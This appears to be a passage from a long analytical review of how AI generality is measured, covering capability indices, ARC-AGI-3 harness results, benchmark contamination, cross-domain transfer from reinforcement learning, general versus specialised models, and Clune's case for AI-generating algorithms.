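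Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Its published scores go from 125.8 for GPT-4 (March 2023) to 167 for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026). The 17-point gap between GPT-5 and Astra is easier to interpret as a difference in benchmark scores. On a benchmark where GPT-5 is expected to get 50%, Astra should get about 80% if the slope is 0.08, as it is for WeirdML, and about 97% if the slope is 0.21, as it is for ARC-AGI, an earlier relative of ARC-AGI-3. Ratios between Epoch's scores are meaningless because the scale's zero point is arbitrary, so a score of 167 does not make Astra 11% more capable than GPT-5.

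The ECI mainly captures the second meaning of generality, higher scores on a shared set of tasks. It includes a model only if at least four of its benchmark scores fall between 10% and 90%, so AlphaGo and a loan classifier built by auto-sklearn would have no score. The ECI can therefore track progress among large general models, but it can't compare them with most of what the AI-powered branch has produced.

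### Profiles instead of one number

Another approach is to report abilities separately. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI systems with a well-educated adult in ten areas drawn from an influential theory of human cognitive abilities. The areas include general knowledge, mathematics, working memory and speed, and each counts for 10% of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 just under 60%, but both scored zero for storing new long-term memories. The total alone doesn't show such gaps, because a system with full marks in six areas and zero in the other four would get the same 60% as a system that scored 60% in every area.

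Lexin Zhou and colleagues (2025) rate the questions as well as the models. A language model follows written guidelines to rate each question on 18 scales, such as how much logical reasoning or knowledge of the natural sciences it requires. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. Suppose a question needs reasoning at level 2 and knowledge at level 4. A model at level 3 on both scales will probably fail it for lack of knowledge, and more training in reasoning wouldn't help. Such ratings can also indicate how far a new task is from those a model can already do, which neither an average nor a common factor can.

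Both methods depend on people choosing the right abilities to measure. The *ADELE technical blog*, from Zhou's project, cautions that AI may need a different range of tests from the one psychologists developed for humans. It also cites conflicting factor analyses from 2023, in which Ryan Burnell and colleagues found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) and David Ilić found only one.

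### ARC-AGI-3

The benchmarks in these analyses mostly test familiar kinds of task. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that Chollet co-founded, describes a test of unfamiliar ones. Each game in the test is played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press a few keys or click on a cell, and has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal by trial and error. The games use no words, numbers or cultural symbols. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept only games that at least two of them could finish.

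The score depends on how few actions the AI takes to solve each level. If a typical successful human needs *h* actions for a level and the AI needs *a*, the AI gets (h/a)², with a cap on the credit for beating the human. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25% for that level. Later levels count for more, and unfinished levels get nothing. A score of 50% doesn't mean that the AI solved half the games. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

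When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported these results on 55 games that the foundation doesn't publish:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
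| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

"Harness" is another word for scaffold. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets Astra carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and shortens long conversations by *compaction*, which OpenAI describes as summarising them. OpenAI had found a similar effect in July, when these two features raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

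Astra's parameters were the same in both harnesses but its scores differed, so each score reflects the model and harness together. Astra did better in the Provider Adapter with no extra reasoning than in the Standard harness with maximum reasoning. The Standard results are the better basis for comparing trained models, and there Astra's 62.7% is a large advance on Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including TNW's own, instead compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, and so credited the model with the harness's contribution. The Provider Adapter results are more useful for judging what OpenAI's technology can do when properly set up.

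The two features of the Provider Adapter are general, and OpenAI also uses them in its products. When a scaffold instead contains strategies for particular games, much of the skill comes from the people who wrote it. In early tests, one specially designed scaffold raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another.

ARC-AGI-3 also shows how much Chollet's "efficiency" depends on what we count. In the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. But reasoning doesn't count as an action, and that run cost about $315 per game, compared with about $13 per attempt for a human tester before bonuses. The score also leaves out the data used to train Astra. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, partly because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

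### How a test can overstate breadth

*Contamination* occurs when a model has trained on the test material. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think on an earlier ARC benchmark made of coloured grids, the prompt showed the colours only as numbers and didn't name the benchmark. In its reasoning, the model still correctly matched 3 with green and 6 with magenta, which suggests that its training data included a good deal of ARC material.

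Secret questions prevent a model from memorising the answers, but a developer can still generate millions of similar puzzles, have a model solve them, and train on the solutions that pass an automatic check. The model then does well without having to adapt to anything new. *ARC-AGI-3* therefore makes its private games unlike its public ones. This makes practice on imitations of the public games less useful, but outsiders can't rule it out for any model trained since those games appeared.

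Benchmarks can also agree because they share a format. Many consist of multiple-choice questions, so a model that is good at eliminating wrong options will gain on all of them. Haznitrama and colleagues gave models the same 200 pattern puzzles with eight options to choose from and then with a blank to fill in:

| Model | Multiple choice | Free answer |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 69.0% | 55.5% |
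| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.0% | 38.5% |
| GPT-5 | 54.0% | 60.5% |

GPT-5 went from last to first. However, each model was tested only once, so gaps of a few points could be due to chance. The form of the input also affects scores. In a memory game, GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 with pictures alone and 0.99 when text accompanied them.

The third threat is that averages can hide failures. For example, the average for the 16 jointly trained walking robots hid two that had almost lost the ability to walk. Reporting a separate score for each benchmark helps, but Hardy and colleagues show that two models with equal scores on every benchmark can still differ in their underlying abilities, because different mixes of general and specific skills can produce the same scores. When they re-ranked the models by the general factor alone, only one model from the leaderboard's top 1% remained in the top 1%.

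### A fair comparison of the two branches

A fair comparison of the branches would give each the same compute, data and human effort, and test both on the same unseen tasks. Comparing the best foundation model with the best product of an automated search would not be fair, because the two will differ in almost every respect.

The compute counted for a search should include what it spent on candidates it discarded. If the outer algorithm is itself a language model, its pretraining counts too, unless both sides may use the same model. The number of tasks also matters, because the branches spend compute at different times. Suppose a foundation model needs 10,000 processor-hours of pretraining and then 1 hour per task, while an automated search needs 100 hours of preparation and then 10 per task. The search uses less compute for fewer than 1,100 tasks, and the foundation model uses less for more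 than that. Which branch does better under a fixed budget could therefore depend on whether the comparison includes 50 tasks or 5,000.

Both sides should have the same training data and the same number of labelled examples of each new task. Synthetic data need particular care, because a model that generates training text passes on some of what it learned from its own training data.

Human effort is the hardest of the four to measure. People choose the training mixture for a foundation model and define the search space and scoring rule for an automated search. An experimenter could record the hours spent on this work, and should at least require both teams to freeze their systems before anyone on either team sees the test.

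Outsiders should then write the tasks, in several formats and with varying similarity to the known training data, and publish each task's result as well as the average. All systems should also use the same interface for each task. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), which tests scaffolds on ARC-AGI-3 and other benchmarks, counts even a game with a changed description as a different environment, and keeps the description fixed when comparing agents.

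Since most current systems combine the branches, the most practical comparison would start from one pretrained model. Two teams would get the same extra budget, which one would use for further training and the other for an outer algorithm that improves the model or its scaffold. Any difference in their results on the unseen tasks would measure what the outer algorithm adds to breadth. Methods that use no pretrained model, such as AutoML-Zero, would need a separate comparison that starts from scratch.

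## The case that a single foundation model gives the broadest competence

The argument for a single foundation model has three premises: the model's abilities improve together across domains, it can do tasks nobody trained it for, and it eventually outperforms systems built for one domain. If all three are true, developers can broaden the model's competence by training it further, and they have little reason to build a separate system for each field.

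### How far training in one field carries over

The main evidence that abilities rise together is the common factor in benchmark scores, but that factor could also come from training each new model on more kinds of task than the last. Researchers can test this explanation by training a model in one field and measuring how its performance changes in others. Most of these experiments use reinforcement learning on mathematics or programming, because a computer can check the answers.

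*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 20 open models tuned for reasoning. Most that did well in mathematics failed to carry their gains to other fields. The training method seemed to matter most, so the team trained one base model, Qwen3-14B, on the same mathematics problems in two ways. The version trained to imitate a larger model's worked solutions fell from 29.7% to 21.9% on a programming benchmark and from 69.2% to 42.3% at following instructions. The version trained by reinforcement learning, guided only by the correct answers, rose to 40.6% in programming and 70.0% at following instructions.

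The team summarised transfer with an index:

index = 100 × (average relative gain outside mathematics) / (average relative gain in mathematics)

The reinforcement-learning version scored about 80 on the index for other reasoning tasks, but it would have scored about 15 without one planning benchmark, ACPBench. Accuracy on that benchmark rose from 10.7% for the base model to 65.4%, a relative gain of 511% that is so large partly because the starting score was low. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 54.3% for the same base model on ACPBench, so much of the apparent gain probably came from how the first team prompted or scored the base model.

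Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained two models by reinforcement learning on 48,000 mathematics problems. These are some of their results, in percent:

| Benchmark | Qwen3 before | Qwen3 after | Gemma 3 before | Gemma 3 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 75.5 | 87.4 | 80.9 | 82.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.4 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
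| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| ToolUse (using software tools) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |
| WildGuardTest (refusing harmful requests) | 74.0 | 66.3 | 77.1 | 75.9 |

Outside mathematics, Qwen3 improved on 8 of 14 benchmarks and Gemma 3 on only 4. One likely reason is that the Gemma model had already been instruction-tuned, while the Qwen model had only been pretrained. Some of Qwen's gains may have come from learning to answer questions at all, which practice in almost any subject would teach.

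An experiment with a smaller Qwen model supports this. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the model on 5,000 prompts each, using either mathematics problems with checked answers or ordinary chat requests scored by a reward model. Chat training raised the MATH500 score from 71.6% to 79.2%, and mathematics training raised it to 79.8%. Both kinds of training raised the score on a programming test from 58.5% to over 82%. Better formatting explains little of the MATH500 improvement, because only 1.8% of the original model's answers were correctly reasoned but badly formatted. Most of the improvement came from fewer reasoning mistakes. Both kinds of training seem to have brought out abilities the model had acquired in pretraining.

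Conversational performance depended much more on the kind of training. On AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge compares chatbot answers, the original model won 4.3% of comparisons. Mathematics training raised this to 29.9% and chat training to 61.2%.

How much a model improves in one field after training in others may also depend on how much of that field it saw in pretraining. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, trained models on 3,000 examples from one of six domains at a time. Performance in mathematics, programming and science improved after training in other domains. Performance on logic puzzles, questions about tables, and "simulation" (predicting what a piece of code will do) improved meaningfully only after training on examples from the same domain. The team attributes this difference to pretraining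 data containing plenty of mathematics, code and science but little of the other three.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferability for General Reasoning*, found more transfer to simulation in small models. Training on tables raised simulation scores by 14.6 percentage points, while training on mathematics raised them by 5.0. Mathematics, the usual choice for reinforcement learning, was among the domains that helped the others least. Yang and colleagues then built a program that favours domains whose training updates point in similar directions to those of other domains, as measured by cosine similarity. It raised average accuracy by up to 2.8 points over a program based only on how much the model was currently learning from each domain.

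Other studies are just as divided. *REASONING GYM* (2025) found that practice on games improved algebra by 21.8%, though the models stayed poor at the games. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found that mathematics training barely helped with programming or science and made larger models worse at logic puzzles. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) found, as Huan and colleagues did, that reinforcement learning does less damage than imitation, but it found only limited gains outside mathematics.

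Cheng, Huang and colleagues offer an explanation for such mixed results. In their mathematical account, a language model first picks a strategy and then carries it out. Reinforcement learning makes successful strategies more common, including on tasks that need a different approach. In an idealised limit, the model keeps only the set of strategies *S* that training supports most, in their original proportions. If *M* is the set of strategies that work on a new task, the chance of picking one of them becomes

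P(*S* and *M*) / P(*S*)

where P is the probability before training. Suppose a model faced with scheduling problems writes equations 40% of the time, works backwards 10%, tries every case 30% and guesses 20%. Mathematics training favours writing equations and working backwards, so their probabilities rise to 80% and 20%. If only equations can solve a particular problem, the model's chance of choosing the right strategy doubles. If the problem requires trying every case, its chance falls from 30% to zero.

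A real model would rarely lose a strategy completely, but Cheng, Huang and colleagues found some narrowing after training. Across 240 questions with 16 answers each, the average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) also traces failures of transfer to the choice of strategy. It describes models that solve their training problems by valid reasoning but do poorly on unfamiliar ones, and reports that changing the strategies they learn improves transfer significantly.

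Abilities in mathematics, programming and science tend to rise together, at least when a model has the relevant background from pretraining. Conversation, following instructions and refusing harmful requests mostly need their own training. This is evidence against the idea that one underlying ability improves everything, but it is weaker evidence against using a single model. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, training on a mixture of all six domains beat training on any one domain, even on that domain's own tests. A single model can become broadly competent through training on many things, provided they don't interfere with each other too much.

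### Tasks that nobody trained it for

It is hard to find a task that is certainly new to a model trained on much of the internet. Tasks can also be new to different degrees. A problem from last week's programming contest is a new example of a familiar task, and addition in base 9 is an unusual version of one. A game whose rules the player must discover may be a new kind of task.

The simplest check for memorisation is to test a model on problems written after its training data were collected. For *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), OpenAI tested its models on contests held after that point and also searched the training data for similar problems. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote new school mathematics problems to match a popular benchmark. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, but the leading models showed little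 sign of having memorised the old ones. These checks are good evidence that models can solve new problems, although the models had been trained on problems of the same kinds.

Changing the rules of a familiar task is more demanding. In 2023, Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues gave language models tasks such as arithmetic in base 9 and chess with some of the starting pieces swapped. The models did better than chance on many of these tasks, but consistently worse than on the normal versions. They had learned some skills that carried over to the new rules, along with habits that worked only under the usual ones. The size of the gap in these 2023 models is weak evidence about current ones.

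A third approach is to remove the suspected training. The developers of Tabula-8B, a language model for tables, reported accuracy 5 to 15 points higher than that of XGBoost (a standard method that uses decision trees) and TabPFN. According to Rezaee, later researchers gave the same base model instruction tuning without any tables, and it reached 92.2% of Tabula-8B's average accuracy in classification. It is unclear whether this shows that the model could handle tables without specific practice, because the same researchers found test data in the training set that the usual search for duplicates had missed, and another audit found contamination in four of eight popular table benchmarks.

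Researchers can also ask, as they did about self-play, whether a model could already do a task before a particular round of training. If its chance of solving a problem in one attempt is *p*, its chance of solving it at least once in *N* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^N

With *p* at 0.1%, 1,024 attempts give a 64% chance. Cheng, Huang and colleagues made this comparison for Qwen3 before and after its mathematics training:

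| Benchmark | Before, 1 attempt | After, 1 attempt | Before, 1,024 attempts | After, 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 73.0% | 87.1% | 97.8% | 96.6% |
| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | 15.7% | 33.5% | 90.0% | 83.3% |
| CodeContests (programming) | 19.7% | 25.8% | 63.1% | 63.7% |
| BoxNet (planning how to move boxes) | 3.8% | 9.9% | 34.0% | 51.0% |

On the two mathematics benchmarks in the table, training made the model much more reliable without increasing the range of problems it could solve. But on AIME 2025, its score with 1,024 attempts rose from 76.7% to 83.3%. The loss on AIME 2024 and the gain on AIME 2025 are each only two problems out of 30. Some successes in 1,024 attempts could also be lucky guesses, because AIME answers are whole numbers below 1,000.

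The BoxNet results are more encouraging because the model could solve 50% more planning problems after training only on mathematics. Gemma 3 also solved more of them when given 1,024 attempts, though its success rate on a single attempt fell. Even so, training may have made a useful but extremely rare strategy a little more common, rather than creating a new skill.

The team also looked directly for new strategies and found that 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy missing from the original model's 16 answers to the same question. But a strategy that the original model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 answers, so many of these strategies may not have been new.

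The evidence of competence is therefore strong for new examples of familiar tasks and moderate for altered versions. For entirely new kinds of task, the best evidence is GPT-6 Astra's performance in the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, although outsiders can't rule out that it was trained on similar games. Proving novelty matters less in practice than in theory, because someone who needs help with an unusual spreadsheet benefits just as much if the model has read about a similar one. It matters more when a task is unlike anything people have written about, because the user can't rely on the model's past results.

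### General models in programming contests

OpenAI's paper compares a general model with one that people had prepared for a particular contest, the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), in which school students write programs to solve difficult problems. To prepare, OpenAI gave its o1 model further reinforcement learning on programming, which produced o1-ioi. Engineers then designed a procedure for using it:

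1. Split each problem into the parts that earn separate points, and generate 10,000 programs for each part.
2. Have the model write test inputs, and group together the programs that give the same outputs.
3. Rank the groups with a learned scoring function and penalties for failing tests.
4. Submit programs from the best groups, up to the contest's limit of 50 per problem, starting with the hardest parts.

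The later o3 model had no such procedure for programming contests. In the IOI test, OpenAI sampled 1,024 programs per problem and submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation to produce. The ratings below come from simulated contests on Codeforces, a programming site that rates its contestants much as chess players are rated:

| System | Codeforces rating | IOI 2024 points, 50 submissions |
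|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | Not reported |
| o1-ioi, extra training only | 1807 | 156 (random choice of programs) |
| o1-ioi with the full procedure | 2214 | 213 |
| o3 | 2724 | 395.64 |

The hand-made procedure raised o1-ioi's rating by 407 points, three times as much as its extra training did, but o3 was rated another 510 points higher. Under the chess rating formula, a 510-point lead means winning about 95% of the time. o3 had also learned its own version of one of the engineers' ideas. On some problems, it wrote a simple but slow program and used it to check the answers of a faster one.

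The comparison has a serious confound, because OpenAI trained o3 with much more computation than o1. It shows that a stronger general model can overtake a weaker one that has expert help, but it doesn't show how much the same help would have added to o3. OpenAI also tested o3 on the IOI problems after the contest, whereas o1-ioi competed under live conditions.

Later work suggests that expert procedures are still useful. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) used a method much like the one for o1-ioi, generating many candidate programs, grouping them by behaviour and ranking them. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b reached the gold-medal standard at IOI 2025 with this method. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) also specialises the model itself, using selected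 problems, synthetic solutions, reinforcement learning and repeated correction of its programs.

The general model has therefore replaced programming systems that people built from scratch, but specialising still helps. Each new model may learn some of the old procedures, and engineers can then add new ones. o3 has a clear advantage in breadth because it doesn't need a new procedure for each kind of work. Without any specialised strategy, it also scored 22.8 percentage points higher than o1 on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs.

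### From specialised provers to general models in mathematics

A similar change has occurred at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In July 2024, Google DeepMind tried two specialised systems on the competition's problems. AlphaProof wrote proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step, and AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry. People first had to translate the problems into formal language, and the systems took up to three days on some of them. Together they solved four of the six problems and scored 28 out of 42, one point short of a gold medal.

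A year later, an advanced version of Google's Gemini Deep Think read the 2025 problems in ordinary language and wrote its proofs within the contest's 4.5-hour sessions. It solved five problems and scored 35 points, enough for gold. OpenAI announced the same score for an experimental general-purpose model, with former medallists as graders. By 2026, OpenAI was reporting that its general model GPT-5.6 Sol had solved open problems in mathematics, a harder test than any student contest.

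The specialised and general systems were less distinct than this history suggests. AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 both contained language models, and Google gave Deep Think extra training on theorem proving, as well as a collection of good solutions and some general advice about Olympiad problems. The 2024 and 2025 contests also used different problems, so the scores don't measure progress precisely.

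In 2025, the company Harmonic reported that its specialised prover, Aristotle, had also solved five of that year's six Olympiad problems, with proofs in Lean. A general model can now match a specialised prover in Olympiad mathematics and work from a problem's ordinary wording, but specialised systems still offer proofs that a computer can verify. The general model's larger advantage is that it can also do other kinds of work.

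### Data with a structure that text doesn't capture

Programming and mathematics suit language models because people already write both as text. Rezaee asks whether language models can also replace specialised methods for data with a different structure. His review of 186 papers covers nine kinds of data: tables, graphs, time series, images, chemistry, code, knowledge graphs (facts stored as links, such as "Paris is the capital of France"), point clouds (sets of points in space) and protein structure.

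Specialised networks often have assumptions about the data built into their design. A graph neural network, for example, works on graphs, which are sets of points and the connections between them, such as towns and roads. The numbering of the towns doesn't matter, so the network gives the same answer for every numbering, and ten towns can be numbered in 3,628,800 ways. A language model reads the towns in some order, and its answer can depend on that order.

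Rezaee separates four abilities that people often treat as one. For the map of towns, they would be:

- **Describe:** the model can explain that the numbering doesn't matter.
- **Preserve:** the input it receives still contains the information about which towns are connected.
- **Compute:** its answer stays the same when someone renumbers the towns.
- **Learn:** it can acquire this behaviour from a realistic amount of data and computation.

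A model may have one of these abilities without the others. Rezaee judges that language models can describe the relevant structure in all nine kinds of data, but that they fully preserve it only in knowledge graphs and fully compute with it in none. A direct test of computing would measure

max over π of |f(x) − f(π(x))|

where f(x) is the model's output for input *x* and π is a change that shouldn't matter, such as a new numbering. If a model gives a 90% chance that two towns are connected and the worst renumbering lowers this to 60%, the result is 0.3. A graph neural network would score zero. Rezaee found only two studies with a related measure, and both used a weaker version. Most papers report only accuracy, which doesn't reveal how a model reached its answers.

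Bahare Fatemi and colleagues at Google (2023) showed how much the form of the input can affect a language model's accuracy. They kept the graph, the task and the model the same and changed only how the text described the graph. For example, one text might list pairs of connected points, while another describes the same connections as friendships between people. The choice of text changed accuracy by 4.8 percentage points on the least affected task and 61.8 points on the most affected.

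Two complete lists of the same connections contain the same information, so Rezaee's conclusion that some texts fail to preserve the structure is doubtful. The model may have had the information it needed but been less able to compute with it in some forms. Either way, users can't depend on a method whose accuracy varies so much with wording. In a follow-up, the same group replaced the text with input from a small network that encodes graphs, and accuracy rose by up to 73 points.

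The best evidence on time series comes from Mingtian Tan and colleagues (2024), who studied three forecasting systems built around pretrained language models. They removed or replaced the language model in each and compared the results on 13 datasets. In most comparisons the simpler versions forecast better, with far fewer parameters and up to a thousand times less computing time. Replacing the language model's pretrained parameters with random ones did not make the forecasts worse either. Rezaee adds that shuffling the order of the input hardly changed the forecasts, although order is central to a time series. This removal test, applied here to a component, shows that these three systems gained nothing from the language model's pretraining.

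Language models do better in some other cases. They can beat standard methods on tables with a handful of labelled rows, because they learned something in pretraining about what the columns mean, but they lose this advantage as labels accumulate. They handle mazes and maps well when someone has turned the picture into symbols. MoLFormer, trained on 1.1 billion molecules written as strings of characters, beat graph neural networks on several chemical tasks. Some comparisons are less fair than they look. In one test on knowledge graphs, the language-based method won, but it received written descriptions that the other methods didn't.

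When text falls short, researchers often add back the structure it leaves out. Two groups working on proteins added information about three-dimensional shape to models that had used only sequences, and chemists reconnected language models to tools that represent molecules as graphs. Rezaee calls this relocating specialisation, because the specialised part moves elsewhere in the system instead of disappearing. He finds the best recent results where a language model chooses and directs specialised tools rather than replacing them.

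### Limits of the review

Rezaee screened all the papers for the review alone and tried to measure the effects of this. A repeatable search recovered 85.8% of the papers in a reference set, and his screening decisions agreed moderately with those of an independent rater (0.53, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). About 40% of the papers were preprints without confirmed peer review. Coverage is also uneven, as the review bases its conclusions on 21 sources for graphs, two for protein structure and one for code.

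The judgement on code rests on models that correctly predicted the output of short programs at most 67% of the time. Much of the evidence comes from 2023 and 2024 models, so it can't establish what the strongest current models do. Rezaee also found no study that scaled up a language model and a matching specialised network together and measured the gap between them. The gap could be closing with scale, or the specialised networks could be improving just as fast.

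The review is also limited to models that process data as language, which are only one kind of foundation model. TabPFN, a foundation model for tables, contains no language model. Chronos and TiRex are pretrained on many time series and forecast them without reading text. The success of these models is evidence against the language model as a universal tool, but it supports pretraining one model on broad data. However, each of them is built for one kind of data, which limits its breadth.

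### Where the premises hold

All three premises hold best in programming and mathematics. Training in either one can improve performance in the other, and models solve problems written after their training. General models also match or beat earlier specialised systems, although further specialisation can still raise their scores. Performance on science questions often improves with this training too, but the experiments on transfer don't compare general models with systems built for particular sciences.

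A single model can be competent at conversation and following instructions because developers also train it for those tasks, and training on mathematics is a poor substitute. In the direct tests that Rezaee found, general language models did not overtake specialised methods on graphs, time series or images that hadn't been turned into symbols. On tables, general models overtake specialised methods mainly when labels are very scarce.

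A single foundation model could come second to a specialist in every field and still be the broadest system available, if it covered more fields than any rival. Its breadth depends mainly on whether it can take on new work without more training. The evidence that it can is good for work that resembles its training data, but much weaker for other work.

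## The case that AI-built AI will give the broadest competence

A foundation model is least reliable on work unlike anything in its training data, and people can collect only a limited amount of data. Jeff Clune, one of POET's builders, has proposed letting AI choose what an AI learns from and design the rest of the system too. *AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) calls a program that could do this an *AI-generating algorithm*. It would start from something simple and learn for itself how to produce general AI, which Clune defined roughly as AI at least as smart as humans.

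### Clune's argument

Clune compared this route with the "manual path" that most researchers were following, in which they discover the parts of intelligence one at a time and somebody must eventually fit them together. He listed more than fifty candidate parts, such as attention, memory and planning, and called the list "very partial". Parts that work well alone may work badly together, and fifty parts make 1,225 pairs. Clune thought combining them might take one very large team years or decades, like the Apollo programme, whereas most AI researchers work in small teams that publish a few papers a year.

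Clune gave three main reasons to expect more from automation. One was that learned solutions have repeatedly replaced hand-designed ones in machine learning. In computer vision, programmers first tried to write the whole system by hand. They then designed detectors for edges and textures and let a learning algorithm decide how to use them. From about 2012, networks learned the detectors as well. These networks performed better, and the same method suited many more visual tasks. Clune expected learned solutions to replace hand-designed learning methods next.

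Clune also argued that an AI-generating algorithm could easily use all the computing power it was given. He cited Richard Sutton, a reinforcement-learning researcher, who had observed that simple methods able to exploit massive computation tend to win in the long run. Finally, Clune pointed to evolution, a simple process that started with the simplest replicators and eventually produced the human mind. Because of this precedent, he considered automation the only approach we can be certain works.

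An AI-generating algorithm would need to automate three things, which Clune called pillars. Researchers have made progress on each, but people still supplied part of the answer:

| Pillar | Example | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Architectures | Zoph and Le's search for image networks | The kinds of layer and connection to choose from |
| Learning algorithms | DiscoRL's update rule | The games in which it learned the rule |
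| Learning environments | POET's obstacle courses | The simulator and the types of obstacle |

Clune thought the third pillar was the hardest and least studied. It also matters most for breadth, because an agent can't learn a skill that its environment never requires. Self-play had produced superhuman Go players, but he pointed out that playing Go would never teach an agent to drive or write poetry. POET had the same limitation, since it could make gaps wider and stumps taller but couldn't add a door or a game of chess to its courses.

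Clune doubted that a search could find the best environments by scoring them on how much general intelligence they produce, even with a perfect definition of it. An IQ test can't guide a search that starts from bacteria, because every bacterium scores zero. Worse, a score can mislead the search. The microwave oven came out of radar research, and an engineer who kept only inventions that heated food slightly faster would have discarded radar.

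Clune preferred an *open-ended* search, which keeps producing new challenges and solving them without a final goal. He suggested rewarding an environment if agents from earlier environments learn it faster than untrained agents do but still have something to learn from it. For example, a course with both stumps and gaps would qualify if walkers trained on stumps couldn't cross it at first but quickly learned how. A course of random shocks would fail because earlier skills wouldn't help. Clune offered this rule as a starting point for experiments and admitted that he didn't know the right reward.

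He thought an AI-generating algorithm was more likely than the manual path to produce general AI first, but he had "high uncertainty" and believed either could get there first. In the near to middle term, he expected the manual path to produce the more useful systems. He wanted researchers to pursue both regardless of which was faster, because the automated path could show how intelligence arises and building a mind by hand could show how it works.

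### How the argument has held up

Clune's prediction has not held for architecture so far. In 2019, he expected automated search to replace hand design over the following years and decades. At the time, a network found by search held the record on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. But in later controlled comparisons, networks picked at random from the same search spaces often did about as well as those found by search. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) mentions that all current frontier models use the Transformer, an architecture that people designed in 2017.

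The evidence from learning algorithms supports Clune more strongly. He described a family of methods in which a network learns during a task through changes in its internal activity, while its parameters stay fixed. In-context learning fits this description, and language models acquired it without anyone designing the procedure. DiscoRL's learned rule also matched or beat hand-designed rules on several benchmarks. However, in-context learning came from pretraining on human text, not from an automated search for tasks. Clune had suggested giving an environment generator access to the internet, including its videos and textbooks, but only to speed up the third pillar.

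Computing power turned out not to favour either path. Foundation models benefit from it as readily as any search does, and the scaling law predicts how much each increase will reduce the loss. Clune's point about computation was a good reason to prefer learning to hand-coding, but not to prefer AI-built AI to foundation models, since pretraining is also learning.

The argument from evolution has two weaknesses. The first is the amount of computation required. Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated in 2020 that repeating evolution's work would take about 10⁴¹ operations. She multiplied a rough figure for the computation in all animals' nervous systems, 10²⁵ operations per second, by about a billion years. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so by Cotra's estimate evolution used about 5 × 10¹⁵ times as much. If the computation used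 to train leading models grew fourfold each year, closing that gap would take 26 years. Clune knew that evolution had used an enormous amount of computation, and he predicted that researchers would need many orders of magnitude less by extracting the essential principles. Nobody has yet shown savings on that scale in an open-ended search that starts from nothing.

The second weakness is a selection effect, which Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom described in 2012. Suppose evolution produces intelligent life on only one in a billion suitable planets. Any intelligent observers would still find that it had done so on their own planet. Our existence therefore shows that evolution can produce intelligence, but is weak evidence of how often it does, and an algorithm that copied evolution perfectly might still need a billion attempts. Shulman and Bostrom noted that some evidence avoids this problem.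 Octopuses and crows, for instance, evolved complex behaviour separately from our ancestors, which suggests that at least some of the steps towards intelligence are not extremely rare.

Pretraining on human text fits neither of Clune's paths well. People designed the Transformer and the training procedure, but they didn't build separate parts for translation, arithmetic and programming. Clune had written that if a few simple principles turned out to be enough, the result would look more like an AI-generating algorithm than like manual engineering, and that "true unification would validate" his approach. This makes his forecast hard to refute, since a success for simple hand-designed methods would count in its favour. If the forecast is read more narrowly, as requiring an algorithm that generates its own tasks and starts from scratch, then pretraining was the faster route to today's broad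 systems.

Clune's later work uses human data instead of starting from scratch. In 2022, he and colleagues at OpenAI, led by Bowen Baker, trained a network to imitate 70,000 hours of people playing Minecraft in online videos. They then used reinforcement learning to teach it to make a diamond pickaxe, which takes a skilled human player more than 20 minutes. The pretrained network succeeded in 2.5% of ten-minute episodes. An untrained network given the same reinforcement learning earned almost no reward and didn't even learn to collect wood reliably. This comparison is one of the clearest tests of Clune's original question.

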